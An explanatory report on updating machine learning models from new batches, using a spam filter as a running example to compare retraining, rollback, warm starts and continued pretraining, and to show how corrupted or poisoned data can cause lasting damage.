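# Incremental learning from noisy batches: the cost of retraining and lasting damage from corrupted data

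## How models learn from batches and what makes damage last

Incremental learning is the practice of updating an existing machine learning model with new data instead of training a new model on all the data. Spam filters, fraud detectors and recommender systems often work this way because they keep receiving new data. Retraining from scratch means starting again from random numbers and going through all the stored data, which takes more computation as the data accumulates. Sometimes retraining is impossible because the earlier data is unavailable. IEEE's introductory page *Incremental learning* lists storage cost, privacy and the disappearance of old data as possible reasons. Because each incremental update starts from the model left by the previous one, a bad batch of data can go on affecting the model long after the batch itself is gone.

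### One filter and one bad night

A company might update a simple spam filter every night with the day's mail. The filter holds one number, a weight, for each word. To classify a message, it adds up the weights of the words present to get a score z, then converts z into a probability of spam, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Positive weights raise the probability and negative weights lower it. If the word "invoice" has a weight of −1.0 and no other word in a message affects the score, the probability is 0.27 and the message goes to the inbox.

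At night the labels come in from users' clicks: 1 for spam, 0 for legitimate mail. The loss is a number for how wrong the filter was, here minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. The gradient states, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up. Training moves the weights the other way:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets how far the weights move in one update. For this filter, the gradient for a word that appears in the message is p minus the label. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the correct label of 0, the weight for "invoice" goes from −1.0 to −1.027.

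On Wednesday a fault in the reporting software marks every invoice as spam. The gradient is now 0.27 − 1, or −0.73, and one step takes the weight from −1.0 to −0.927. The wrong label has moved the weight almost three times as far as the right one did, because the gradient grows with the gap between prediction and label. If the night's update takes fifty such steps, the weight ends at about +1.2 and the same message gets a 76% chance of being spam. On Thursday morning the invoices are in the spam folder. (Engineers use "batch" both for the examples behind a single step and for everything that arrives at one time. Wednesday's mail is one batch in the larger sense and fifty in the smaller.)

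Neural networks follow the same rule with millions or billions of weights, but each weight serves many inputs, so fitting new examples disturbs what the network learned from old ones. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums involving the number one, then on sums involving two. After a single round of training on the twos, it could no longer answer the ones. This loss of earlier skills is called catastrophic forgetting. Holding the weights still would prevent it, but the network would lose plasticity, the ability to learn from new data. IEEE traces this tension to Stephen Grossberg, who called it the stability-plasticity dilemma. After a corrupted batch, forgetting can help remove the error, but a network that has lost plasticity will respond poorly to the clean data meant to correct it.

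### Four kinds of disturbance

Random label noise, such as when users occasionally hit the wrong button, harms this filter less than one might expect. If 95% of messages containing "invoice" are legitimate and one label in ten flips at random, 86% are still marked legitimate, so the word's weight shrinks but keeps its sign. Wednesday's errors did more harm because they all affected one kind of message and were all wrong in the same direction. Schlimmer and Granger (1986), in *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data*, made a similar distinction between random errors, such as a temperature sensor reading sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and systematic ones, such as a leaking rain gauge reading low but never high. Their program, STAGGER, counted how often each feature had predicted correctly, and it tolerated systematic errors better than random ones. Which kind does more harm therefore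 depends on the learner and on whether errors outnumber correct examples for some type of input.

Faulty inputs give correctly labeled examples the wrong features. Taylor (2009), in *This morning's spam filter issue*, a post on Google's Gmail blog, described a problem with Gmail's malware filters, which feed the spam engine along with hundreds of other signals. The problem sent some legitimate mail to spam folders for two hours. It affected a filter in use, but if a filter had also trained on mail from those two hours, the malware signal would have appeared on mail that users marked as legitimate. The update would then have reduced the signal's weight, which would have stayed low after engineers repaired the signal.

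Poisoning is deliberate, and an attacker can do it without false labels. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, demonstrated this on SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads. The attacker sends spam that contains a whole English dictionary. Users correctly mark these messages as spam, and the filter then treats ordinary words as signs of spam. With 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000, about 1%, the filter misjudged so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping the filter. The attack's share of the words was much larger than 1%, since 204 of these messages held about seven times as many words as the original training set.

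Concept drift is a real change over time in what a model should predict, not an error. *A Framework for Generating Data to Simulate Changing Environments* attributes drift in spam to changes in users' preferences and to spammers finding new ways past the filter. Schlimmer and Granger give the example of a fox that must revise its model of prey when a rabbit's coat loses its brown in winter. A model that doesn't update after such a change will make mistakes.

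### Why the batch alone cannot settle the question

A software fault marked Wednesday's real invoices as spam. If a gang had instead begun sending fake invoices that morning and users had reported them correctly, the batch could have contained the same words and labels. The gradient would then be the same, so any rule that looks only at the batch must treat both cases alike. Learning from the wrong labels sends real invoices to the spam folder, where they go unpaid, while holding back a correct update lets fraudulent invoices reach the inbox until the update is applied.

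Drift detectors do not remove the difficulty. Many raise an alarm when the error rate climbs, and Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, point out that corruption and real drift can look alike to them. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, objects that such detectors attribute every alarm to real drift, even when the mix of inputs has changed but the relation between inputs and labels has not. Retraining then wastes labels and can make the model's probabilities less accurate. Oda's own monitor distinguished real drift from a change in the input mix without error in 40 runs on test streams. It would not help the company on Wednesday, however, because a labelling fault does change the relation between inputs and labels in the recorded data, and so would look like real drift.

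Checking whether a change persists helps somewhat in telling drift from noise. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the usual rule, that a new concept must remain stable for a while before it counts as drift. This rules out scattered errors, but not a software fault that nobody notices for a month. Detection also depends on the window, the stretch of recent data under comparison. Shorter windows react faster but are less steady. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, argue that the window largely determines which changes a detector reports, and that in practice one often cannot verify whether a reported change took place.

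Better accuracy after an update does not prove that the data really changed. Gower-Winter and colleagues tested methods on 11 data streams. On one of them, Electricity, repeating the last label seen scored 84.8%, while a simple classifier that started afresh whenever a standard detector raised an alarm scored 82.4%. When neighbouring labels are this similar, frequent retraining can improve accuracy even if the alarms are false.

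The company needs information from outside the batch, such as an employee's check of twenty of the invoices or a small set of messages with trusted labels. Nelson and colleagues tried a defence that uses trusted labels. It measures each message's effect on the filter and excludes from training those that do great harm. It worked well against the dictionary attack, but it handles drift poorly, because the first examples of a real change will also lower the filter's score on older messages.

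### How harm outlasts its batch

By Friday the engineers have fixed the fault and correct labels are coming in again. Each real invoice now pulls the weight back down, at a pace that depends on the learning rate and on how many invoices arrive. In so simple a filter most of the harm fades. It can last by four routes:

- Some weights never meet the clean data that would correct them. This filter adjusts a word's weight only on messages containing that word, so a supplier's name that picked up a bad weight on Wednesday keeps it until that supplier writes again.
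- Neural networks build later learning on features, the intermediate patterns that their layers detect, and training may go on using poor early features instead of replacing them.
- The company may store the bad examples and reuse them, either in a replay buffer (a small store of past examples that it mixes into later training to prevent forgetting) or in a full retraining.
- The model's outputs may become later training data. People rarely open their spam folders, so a filter that hides invoices there gets few corrections, and if the company counts uncorrected verdicts as labels, Wednesday's mistakes train the next version.

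Retraining alone does not protect against the third of these. Nelson and colleagues assumed that an organisation retrains SpamBayes periodically, for instance weekly, on all the mail it receives, and the attack succeeded because that mail included the poison.

Persistent damage is a loss of performance that further training on clean data, in the amount tried, does not remove. Ten nights of clean data may fail to remove a loss that a thousand would, so an experiment that stops at ten shows only that the damage lasts ten nights. Irrecoverable damage is a loss that nothing can undo, because neither a good saved copy of the model nor enough clean data remains. Persistence depends on how the model responds to training, while irrecoverability also depends on the archive. If two firms have damaged filters with identical weights, the one that kept Tuesday's filter can restore it in minutes, but the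 one that overwrites its filter every night, deletes old mail and no longer receives the kind of message in question cannot recover.

Both terms concern the model, but fixing a model does not always undo the effects of its mistakes. On 25 April 2025, a machine learning model in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, began marking mail from Gmail accounts as spam. BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025) reports that Microsoft had gone back to the previous version by 1 May, but gives no cause for the fault. The messages had gone into quarantine, where people could still find them. In November 2026, a faulty update to the spam rules of Outlook.com (fixed rules, not a learned model) made Microsoft's servers reject messages outright. Microsoft rolled back that update too, but Windows Central's *That missing Outlook email may never have arrived* explains that recipients had no way to find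 the rejected messages because they had never arrived.

### Repairs, from cheap to expensive

| Repair | What it involves | What must be on hand |
|---|---|---|
| More clean data | Continue the updates and let correct examples pull the weights back | The current model and a supply of trustworthy labels |
| A changed training setting | Train on clean data with, for example, a different learning rate | The current model, clean data and a trusted test set for choosing the setting |
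| Rollback | Return to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, or to an earlier released version | A copy from before the bad batch and a record of when the trouble began |
| Unlearning | Change the trained model to remove the effect of particular training data | The bad examples or some way to identify them; often also good data or records from the original training |
| Retraining from scratch | Train a new model from random weights without the bad data | The clean history, and knowledge of what to leave out |

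This order usually holds when lost learning is considered along with computing. A rollback discards everything the model learned after the checkpoint, including what it learned on good nights, unless the company kept the mail from those nights and can train on it again. If the checkpoint is one night old, the loss is small and rollback may well be the least burdensome repair. If the fault ran for three weeks and the company keeps only seven nightly copies, every copy contains the damage.

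Sadeghian and colleagues simulated a policy that could retrain, raise an alert or roll back. They assumed that a rollback uses a fifth of the resources of a retraining, because it takes deployment work but no training. On the stream they had designated as the test of corrupted data, the policy did roll back, but it still did worse than policies that retrained. Rolling back is therefore not always the best response, even when a good copy of the model is available.

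Retraining from scratch is the most thorough of the five, but a new filter trained on a store that still holds Wednesday's labels will learn the same error again. For both retraining and unlearning, somebody must first work out which examples were bad. For Wednesday's invoices, that means finding out whether a software fault or a gang caused the bad labels.

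## The cost of retraining compared with updating an old model

Updating a spam filter every night saves most of the computing needed to retrain it from scratch. But an updated neural network can be less accurate than a retrained one, even when every batch is clean.

### Half the data first, then all of it

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, measured this loss. They randomly split a set of training images into two halves, trained a network on the first half until it converged, and then continued training it on all the images. This second stage is a warm start, a training run that begins from the weights of an earlier model. For comparison, they trained another network from random weights on all the images. Because the split was random, the distribution of images was the same in both stages.

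They tried an 18-layer ResNet (an image network with shortcuts that carry signals past some layers), a plain three-layer network (a multilayer perceptron), and logistic regression, the same kind of model as the spam filter. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers. They trained each model once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the update rule from the spam example, and once with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. The table gives percent accuracy on held-out images, first for the fresh network and then for the warm start.

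| Model and training rule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, SGD | 56.2 / 51.7 | 18.2 / 15.5 | 89.4 / 87.5 |
| ResNet, Adam | 78.0 / 74.4 | 41.4 / 35.0 | 93.6 / 93.5 |
| Perceptron, SGD | 39.0 / 37.4 | 10.3 / 9.4 | 76.5 / 75.4 |
| Perceptron, Adam | 39.4 / 36.1 | 11.6 / 9.9 | 76.7 / 69.4 |
| Logistic regression, SGD | 40.5 / 39.6 | 16.9 / 16.3 | 28.0 / 28.0 |
| Logistic regression, Adam | 33.8 / 33.3 | 10.2 / 9.9 | 22.4 / 22.2 |

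Warm-starting lowered the ResNet's accuracy by between 1.9 and 6.4 points in five of its six comparisons and by almost nothing in the sixth. These losses look larger when compared with the gain from the extra data. With Adam on CIFAR-100, the ResNet scored 31.5% after training on the first half of the data. A fresh network trained on all the data scored 9.9 points higher, while the warm-started one scored only 3.5 points higher. For the perceptron with Adam on CIFAR-10, doubling the data raised accuracy from 36.0% to 36.1%. Training error doesn't reveal the problem, since fresh and warm-started ResNets fitted their training images equally well.

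Logistic regression was the exception, with warm starts losing at most 0.9 of a point, which Ash and Adams do not count as significant. Its loss surface is convex, so it has no separate valleys to get stuck in, and training heads for the same lowest loss wherever it begins. The company could therefore update its simple filter every night without a significant drop in accuracy from warm starting.

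The accuracies in the table are low for a ResNet, which exceeds 90% on CIFAR-10 with standard methods. Ash and Adams used a small fixed learning rate and did not follow the usual practice of also training on altered copies of the images. The gap may therefore be a different size in a well-tuned system, though it seems likely to exist there too. *FIRE* (2026) describes incrementally trained models as often generalizing worse than fresh ones, and lists noisy labels among the causes. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that loss of plasticity matters less when the data changes gradually instead of abruptly, but the gap on CIFAR-10 appeared without any drift between the two halves of the data.

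Warm starting saved time. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, ResNets trained from scratch took 34.0 minutes on average and reached 55.2% accuracy, while warm-started ones took 13.6 minutes for the second stage and reached 50.8%. When the images arrived 1,000 at a time, the gap widened as the data accumulated. A company that wants the best accuracy must then retrain from scratch on all the data so far whenever a new batch arrives. Even with only one pass per retraining, ten equal batches would require processing 55 batches in total, and a hundred would require 5,050.

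Ash and Adams looked for a way to close the accuracy gap with less computation than retraining from scratch. Stopping the first stage early helped little, because even a few passes over half the data lowered the final accuracy. A strong penalty on large weights improved both networks, to 72.7% for the fresh one and 63.9% for the warm start, but did not close the gap. Some combinations of batch size and learning rate did, and *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) also found this for the learning rate. In Ash and Adams's tests, however, those runs took about as long as a fresh start, and the final weights bore little relation to the initial ones, so the first round of training was wasted.

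The loss is persistent but not irrecoverable, since anyone who has kept the data and can pay for a fresh start can undo it.

### Shrinking the weights and adding noise

The remedy that Ash and Adams propose, shrink and perturb, changes the old weights once before each new round of training:

starting weight = λ × old weight + noise

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, and the noise is a small random number drawn separately for each weight. Setting λ to 1 and adding no noise gives an ordinary warm start, while setting λ to 0 leaves only the noise, so the network trains from scratch.

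Their explanation is that a warm-started network already fits the old images, so these produce tiny gradients, while the new images produce large ones and dominate the training. Shrinking the weights makes the gradients from old and new images more even. In a simple network without bias terms (constants added at each layer), multiplying all the weights by λ multiplies the output scores by λ once for each layer. With three layers and λ = 0.6, the scores fall to 0.6³, or 0.216, of their former size. Their order stays the same, so the network still predicts the same class, but gives it a lower probability.

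Suppose an old image has two possible classes and the correct one leads by 4 points of score. The network gives the correct class a probability of 98.2%, and the gradient on the score, which is again the probability minus the label, is 0.018 in size. After shrinking, the lead is 0.86, the probability is 70% and the gradient is 0.30, so the old image has about sixteen times as much influence on the weights as before.

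In the test with 1,000 new CIFAR-10 images per round, λ = 0.6 gave the same accuracy as fresh networks and trained much faster. Shrinking the weights somewhat more gave better accuracy than fresh networks and still saved time. Adding noise without shrinking worked poorly. Enough noise to raise accuracy to 54.4% made training take 165 minutes, almost five times as long as starting fresh. The combined method also closed the gap with fresh networks for a network that classified film reviews, and it has since been applied to language models. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) starts a larger model from a smaller one, in one case going from 32 million to 286 million parameters, by shrinking the inherited weights to 0.4 of their size and adding noise.

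Ash and Adams's learner keeps every past example and trains on all of them again. Without the old data, whatever the shrinking and the noise erase may not come back. Oh, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling*, tried to avoid this by replacing one large shrink with a tiny one after every training step. For each layer they compute a multiplier:

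multiplier = (λ × initial size + (1 − λ) × current size) / current size

The size of a layer is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. In this formula a larger λ means more shrinking, the reverse of its role in shrink and perturb. With λ at 0.01, each step removes 1% of the layer's growth since the start. For example, a layer that has grown from 10 to 20 is multiplied by 0.995, which shrinks it to 19.9. The method adjusts the bias terms to match, so the rescaling itself does not change which class the network picks.

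Oh and colleagues repeated the warm-start experiment with 100 passes over half the data, then 100 over all of it. Their method, soft weight rescaling, matched or beat the alternatives on every network they tried. The difference was clearest on VGG-16, a large image network, where ordinary weight penalties failed to overcome the effect of the warm start. Soft weight rescaling also beat shrink and perturb on that network, though they used a simplified version of shrink and perturb that mixes in the initial weights instead of fresh noise. They also tested their method in ten stages, each using only the newest tenth of the data, and VGG-16 kept its accuracy from stage to stage.

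The fresh network also made 100 passes over the full data, so the test can show whether the accuracy gap closes but not how much computing is saved. In training without a warm start, the method raised VGG-16's accuracy from 39.1% to 43.5%, but on a smaller network with CIFAR-100, a standard penalty on large weights did better, at 42.2% against 41.3%. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that this penalty often did better. All their batches were clean, so it remains open whether gentle shrinking would help a network forget what it learned from a corrupted batch.

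### Deciding when to retrain

Even with a good way of updating, a company has to decide how often to train. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) treats this decision as an optimization problem. For each batch, the company either retrains and incurs a retraining cost, κ, or keeps the old model and incurs a staleness cost. The aim is to find the sequence of decisions with the lowest total cost.

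Their staleness cost counts errors only where they matter to users. A property firm whose customers ask about mansions has little reason to retrain when only the prices of studio apartments have changed. For a customer's question q, the formula goes through the new data points x:

staleness for q = average of [similarity of q and x × error of the old model on x]

They add this up over all questions and subtract the same sum computed on the data the model trained on, so errors the model made from the beginning do not count. The retraining cost, κ, must also be measured in wrong answers. If retraining takes five seconds and the company sets κ at 150, it treats one second of computing as equivalent to 30 wrong answers.

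The CARA algorithm tunes its retraining rule on 25 past batches. One version retrains when staleness crosses a threshold, another when the staleness accumulated since the last retraining crosses a threshold, and a third at fixed intervals. The baselines were two drift detectors, ADWIN and DDM, and the best schedule in hindsight. On a stream of Australian electricity prices, the threshold version's cost was 8% higher than the hindsight schedule's, averaged over a range of retraining costs. DDM's was 157% higher and ADWIN's 286% higher, so both detectors did worse than a model that was never retrained, whose cost was 17% higher.

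Most of CARA's saving came from retraining less often, an average of 2.4 times against 11.6 for DDM and 20 for ADWIN. Its average accuracy was also lower, at 68% against 73% and 72%, and on a forest-cover data set it was 66% against 76% and 80%. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis describe CARA as more accurate than the detectors while retraining less often. That holds when the retraining cost is low, but over the whole range of costs CARA is better described as a way to reduce total cost, usually with some loss of accuracy.

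Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, objected that CARA assumes nearly stable data and tasks of constant difficulty. Their objective, apart from a constant factor, is

total cost = α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in all periods

where α is the cost of one retraining divided by what the company would lose in a period if every prediction were wrong. If retraining costs $5,000, an error costs $1 and the model makes 10,000 predictions per period, then α is 0.5. Retraining breaks even if it lowers the error rate by ten percentage points for five periods.

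They also derived a quick test of whether to consider retraining at all. Let L be the largest difference in error rate, on the same data, between models trained one period apart. Over T periods, the best schedule contains at most T − √(α/L) retrainings. With ten periods, α = 1 and L = 0.01, the limit is zero. The limit is loose, so a positive value doesn't show that retraining would be worthwhile.

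The UPF method predicts the error of models that have not been trained yet. It fits a linear regression to the records of a few earlier models, using when each was trained, how old it was when tested and how far the data had shifted. It then forecasts a range of total costs for retraining and for keeping the old model, and retrains if the 95th percentile is lower for retraining. Using a high percentile counts uncertainty in a forecast against that option.

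Over ten values of α, UPF had the lowest combined cost on six of seven data sets, and CARA was slightly lower on the seventh, which covered flight delays. On the electricity data with α at 0.1, UPF retrained 2.5 times on average and reached 75% accuracy, for a total cost of 2.24. CARA's threshold version retrained 0.33 times and reached 66%, at a cost of 2.73. The hindsight schedule retrained 5.6 times and reached 83%, at a cost of 1.93, so UPF retrained too rarely. With α at 0.9 on the same data, hardly any retraining was worthwhile, and UPF came within 0.01 of the hindsight cost. Some of the other margins were tiny, such as 0.1293 against 0.1294 on a set of restaurant reviews.

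Both methods judge a model by the incoming labels, so a corrupted batch can mislead them. On the spam filter's bad Wednesday, the old filter's predictions for real invoices would conflict with the labels, making it look badly out of date. CARA would probably retrain, and because it trains each model on the current batch alone, the new filter would learn about invoices only from wrong labels. Thursday's correct labels would then make the new filter look out of date too. The harm would be brief, but the company would pay for two retrainings with no improvement over the old filter. Regol and colleagues mention the risk of deploying a new model, but in their formula the cost of retraining is a known amount, while the cost of a bad update depends on whether the batch was bad.

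### An example with bad updates

Suppose staleness adds $100 of losses for each day since training: nothing on the first day, $100 on the second, $200 on the third. Retraining costs $5,000. If the company retrains every n days, its average daily cost is

5,000 / n + 100 × (n − 1) / 2

Retraining every 10 days is best, at $950 a day ($500 for retraining and $450 for staleness). Retraining every 5 days or every 20 would cost $1,200 a day. If the company can instead update the model each night for $50, staleness never builds up and the total is $50 a day.

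Now suppose that some batches are corrupt, that each bad update costs $20,000, and that the slower schedule would have caught the fault because staff have ten days to notice it. Daily updating saves $900 a day, so it loses money overall once bad batches arrive on more than 4.5% of days (900 / 20,000), or about one day in 22. If a bad update costs $200,000, the limit drops to one day in 222. The cost of a bad update should include everything the repair uses up, such as the training steps that a rollback throws away.

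A warm-start gap also lowers the limit. If the updated model's poorer accuracy costs the company $400 a day, only $500 of the saving is left and the limit falls to 2.5%. Checking the data raises the limit, and even a mediocre check would help this company far more than a better retraining schedule. A check that costs $100 a day and stops four out of five bad batches would raise the original limit from 4.5% to 20%, provided it gives no false alarms.

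### Language models

Large language models cost far more to retrain from scratch. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) had earlier estimated the cost at $40 million for GPT-4 and $30 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, counting energy and hardware depreciation during the final training run.

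Newer runs may cost even more. In November 2026 Epoch AI put the growth in training costs at 3.5 times a year, which would mean a more than fortyfold rise in three years. But Poleg's chart *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch's database up to July 2026, shows only about a tenfold rise since GPT-4, with the most expensive run still in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Outside estimates for the newest models may be missing. All these figures cover only the final training run. Denain and Wu, also writing for Epoch, point out that developing a model costs much more, because companies first run experiments, generate data and train models that they never release. Retraining an existing design on newer data should avoid some of that exploration, but it still requires a final run.

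Continued pretraining avoids most of the final run too. It trains a finished model further on newer documents, still by predicting the next piece of text. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, compared it with retraining on 114 monthly collections of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model of 3 billion parameters on the first month and updated it every month after that, using 440 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in all. They also trained seven models from scratch, each about two years after the last, using 1.16 trillion tokens in total. Updating the one model took 62% less computing.

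The updated model predicted unseen text from earlier months nearly as well as the retrained series did, and it predicted text from the current month better, partly because a retrained model could be up to two years old. Li and colleagues achieved this by lowering the peak learning rate over the years and drawing half of each month's training text from earlier months. When they trained on new text only, the model lost much of its ability to predict older web text. But reusing earlier text hurt predictions on fast-changing subjects. For example, it made the model worse at predicting the documentation of PyTorch, a programming library that appeared only in 2016, because so much of the reused text was older than that.

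The 62% figure depends on how many up-to-date models are needed along the way. The last of the seven retrained models took 220 billion tokens, half as many as the updated model used over the eleven years, so someone who wanted a single model in July 2024 would have needed fewer tokens by retraining. Retraining also gave slightly better results on 22 general tests, with 50.6% against 49.3% for the updated model. Part of this gap may be a warm-start effect. When Li and colleagues took the first month's model and trained it on all the later months at once, it still reached only 49.9%.

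More recent work suggests that an update can be very small. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, updated six public models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with web pages from after their original training. Six billion tokens of carefully selected text worked about as well as 40 billion tokens from a broader selection. The models' original training had used between 2 and 15 trillion tokens. Five of the six models got better at questions about recent news, and average scores on 13 general tests stayed within one percentage point. The models that had trained longest for their size tended to gain least. Öncel and colleagues had no retrained models to compare with, so it is unclear how much more the models would have gained from retraining from scratch.

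They attribute the lack of net forgetting mainly to overlap between the web collections. About 60 to 70% of the addresses in the new collections had appeared in earlier ones, so the update unintentionally replayed old material. The averages stayed stable even though many individual answers changed. On true-or-false questions about events before its original cutoff, the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo2 corrected its answers to 26.0% of the questions after the update, but got 9.3% wrong that it had previously answered correctly.

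## How one bad batch moves a simple model

The damage from a bad update depends on how far it moves the model and how long the model takes to recover. For very simple models, a few lines of arithmetic are enough to calculate both.

### Harm that fades

Suppose the company with the spam filter also keeps an estimate, w, of the average size of a legitimate message. Every night it moves the estimate a fraction r of the way toward that day's average, x:

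new w = w + r × (x − w)

Here r is the learning rate. The true average is 50 kilobytes and the estimate is correct, until one night a logging fault produces a figure of 60. With r = 0.1, the estimate moves to 51. The next two daily figures are both 50, which brings the estimate to 50.9 and then to 50.81. Each clean batch removes a tenth of the remaining shift, so 0.9^k of the original shift is left after k clean batches. The shift halves in about 7 batches and falls below 0.1 kilobytes after 22.

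A larger r repairs the estimate faster but lets each bad batch move it further. With r = 0.5, the same fault moves the estimate by 5, and 6 clean batches bring the error below 0.1. With r = 0.01, the fault moves it by only 0.1, but that error takes 69 batches to halve. The error summed over all the following nights is 10 in every case, so the learning rate only determines whether the error is large and brief or small and long-lasting. If small errors do no harm, the low rate is better, but it also makes the model slower to learn real changes. If messages really grow to 60 kilobytes, an estimate with r = 0.1 needs 22 nights to come within 1 of the new average, and one with r = 0.01 needs 230.

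Longer faults do more damage, though less than proportionally. Ten bad nights in a row at r = 0.1 move the estimate by 6.5, and the error then takes 40 clean nights to fall below 0.1.

A running average, which counts all batches so far equally, follows the same formula with r = 1/n at the nth batch. If the tenth batch is the bad one, it shifts the average by 1, as before. But the learning rate keeps falling, so each clean batch corrects less of the error than the one before. At batch 100 the average is still off by 0.1, while the estimate with a constant rate of 0.1 would be off by less than 0.0001. If the bad batch arrived at batch 100 instead, it would shift the running average by only 0.1. Similarly, with any training schedule that lowers the learning rate over the years, new errors do less damage but old ones take longer to repair.

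### Harm that clean data does not reach

With two weights, some of the harm may never fade. Say the company predicts how many days a customer will take to pay an invoice. Each invoice has two inputs: a 1 that is always present, and a second number that is 1 for invoices in a foreign currency and 0 otherwise. The model multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results. It learns by the rule

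new weights = old weights + r × (target − prediction) × inputs

The weights start at (2, 0), so the model predicts 2 days for every invoice, which is correct. Then a clerk records a foreign invoice, with inputs (1, 1), as paid after 6 days when it really took 2. The model predicts 2, so the error is 4. With r = 0.25, both weights go up by 1, to (3, 1).

From then on, only domestic invoices arrive, with inputs (1, 0) and a correct target of 2. The model predicts 3 for the first one, and the update lowers the base weight to 2.75. After nine such invoices, the base weight is within 0.1 of its old value. The foreign weight does not change, because the rule multiplies every correction by an input of 0. The weights end at (2, 1), and the model will predict 3 days for a foreign invoice for as long as only domestic ones arrive. Its predictions for the domestic invoices are nearly perfect, so a monitor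 that tracks its error would not detect the problem.

Control engineers call the missing condition persistent excitation, which requires the inputs to vary in all directions of weight space over every stretch of some fixed length. Nar and Sastry (2019), in *Persistency of Excitation for Robustness of Neural Networks*, explain that without it, an online learner's error can reach zero while its weights settle on wrong values. According to Saoud, Johnson and Sanfelice (2026), in *Robust Hybrid Finite Time Parameter Estimation Without Persistence of Excitation*, the condition is necessary and sufficient for gradient descent on a linear model to approach the true weights exponentially fast, as the message-size estimate did.

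A direction can also combine several weights. If every invoice had inputs (1, 1), clean data would correct the sum of the two weights but not their difference, so (3, −1) would fit as well as (2, 0). *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) describes the general result that, in linear regression, gradient descent does not change the part of the starting weights that has no effect on predictions for the training data.

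This damage is persistent but not necessarily irrecoverable. Each correctly recorded foreign invoice, followed by enough domestic ones to restore the base weight, removes a quarter of the remaining error in the foreign weight. Nine foreign invoices bring the error below 0.1. If one arrives each month, the repair takes nine months, even if thousands of domestic invoices arrive in between. The company should therefore track recovery by the number of correct foreign invoices processed since the fault rather than the number of nights.

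Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, can repair the foreign weight without any foreign invoices. *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect* (2024) shows that it multiplies the part of the weights that the data does not reach by (1 − learning rate × decay strength) per step. With r = 0.25 and a decay strength of 0.01, the foreign weight would fall below 0.1 after about 920 steps. This repair works because the correct value here is zero. If foreign invoices really took a day longer, weight decay would shrink the correct weight toward zero at the same rate. It would also hold the base weight at about 1.98 instead of 2.

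Saoud and colleagues propose a faster repair for when varied inputs arrive for only a limited time. Their method runs gradient descent at two speeds from the same starting weights. The inputs determine what fraction of the initial error each run has left, so the method can calculate the true weights by comparing the two results. If the true weights are constant and the measurements exact, the answer is correct after a preset time. But this method too needs some inputs that involve the foreign weight.

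Neural networks may have many such unreached directions even when their data is varied. Nar and Sastry argue that the signals each layer passes to the next come to vary in only a few directions as training proceeds, and they confirm this mathematically for networks without nonlinear steps between the layers.

### Early errors and late errors

Both calculations suggest that an error early in training should do no more harm than the same error later, because more clean data follows it. Chatterjee, Ganguly and colleagues (2020) reported the opposite in *An Empirical Study of Incremental Learning in Neural Network with Noisy Training Set*. They trained three models on Iris, a data set of flower measurements from three species, using 40 flowers in two steps of 20, and tested them on 80 others. They put wrong labels in the first half of the training set, the second half or both. The models were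 a perceptron (a single layer of weights), a feed-forward network with hidden layers, and a radial basis function network, whose hidden units respond according to an input's distance from a central point.

The table gives percent accuracy for four shares of wrong labels.

| Model | Place of the errors | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | Whole set | 96.45 | 60 | 46.67 | 30.44 |
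| Perceptron | First half | 96.67 | 60 | 45.2 | 28.55 |
| Perceptron | Second half | 100 | 100 | 93.33 | 85.69 |
| Feed-forward network | Whole set | 96.67 | 60 | 49 | 30 |
| Feed-forward network | First half | 96.67 | 60 | 43.67 | 28.40 |
| Feed-forward network | Second half | 100 | 100 | 96.67 | 88.54 |
| Radial basis network | Whole set | 97.8 | 70.65 | 48.9 | 36 |
| Radial basis network | First half | 97 | 72 | 52.45 | 36 |
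| Radial basis network | Second half | 100 | 100 | 98.2 | 94.44 |

At 50%, the perceptron scored 85.69% when the errors were in the second half, but only 28.55% when they were in the first half, worse than guessing among three species. Chatterjee and colleagues found the same pattern on Wine, a data set with 13 measurements per sample, which they split into three steps of 20. They conclude that the location of the errors matters more than their number.

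The size of this effect is hard to believe. If the percentages are shares of all 40 labels, then at 50% all 20 labels in the affected half are wrong. The perceptron would have trained only on wrong labels in its second step and still classified six flowers in seven correctly. The message-size estimate shows how different the expected result is. Suppose 20 figures are each 10 too high and 20 are correct, with r = 0.1. The final error is 1.1 if the bad figures come first and 8.8 if they come last. With a running average, it is 5 in either order.

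A falling learning rate could reverse the order, making early errors more damaging than late ones. If r were 0.1 in the first step and 0.01 in the second, early errors would leave the estimate off by 7.2 and late ones by 1.8. So the Iris result might hold for some training schedule, but Chatterjee and colleagues don't give the learning rates or say how many passes they made over the data in each step.

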